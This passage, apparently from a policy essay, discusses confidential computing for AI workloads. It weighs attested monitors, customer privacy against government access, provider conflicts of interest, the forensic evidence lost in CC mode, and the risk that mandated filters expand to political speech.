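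No cloud provider or regulator is publicly known to rely on an attested monitor. Jin and colleagues ran theirs as a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related technique that lets a developer prove its model passed a safety test without handing over the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attesting workloads on AI chips still needs research and development before it is good enough for regulators.

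### Whom the secrecy protects

Heim and colleagues want providers to watch their customers, but they also want confidential computing to protect customers from governments. They mention China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A foreign company, a newspaper or an opposition party would have good reason to want a provider that cannot read its data, even if the provider behaves well.

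The provider may not be a neutral overseer either. Google develops its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider and a lab with shared interests have an incentive to file false reports together. In that case, an attested monitor that a regulator could check would be better evidence than the provider's word.

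The strongest argument against this secrecy is that it makes misuse harder to investigate afterward. If a tenant uses rented GPUs to attack a hospital, the provider has records of who rented the machines and when, but not of what ran on them. On an ordinary server, the provider could save a copy of the memory for the police. In CC mode, cutting the power to stop the attack also destroys the keys, and with them most of the evidence. Investigators would have to rely on the tenant's logs and whatever the victim recorded.

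How much it matters that the provider cannot see the workload depends on the misuse. A very large training run is hard to hide from the company that supplies the GPUs. A criminal who needs only a few GPUs could download an open model and run it on their own computer with no provider watching, so confidential computing adds less danger than it might seem. The hardest cases are in between, such as a group that needs several hundred GPUs to adapt a model for cyberattacks and can afford to rent them through a respectable-looking company.

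Requiring an attested monitor only for tenants above a size threshold would not affect most customers' privacy. But a government that could require a filter for weapons recipes could also require one for political dissent. If the filter's code had to be public, tenants and their users could at least see what it was designed to detect.
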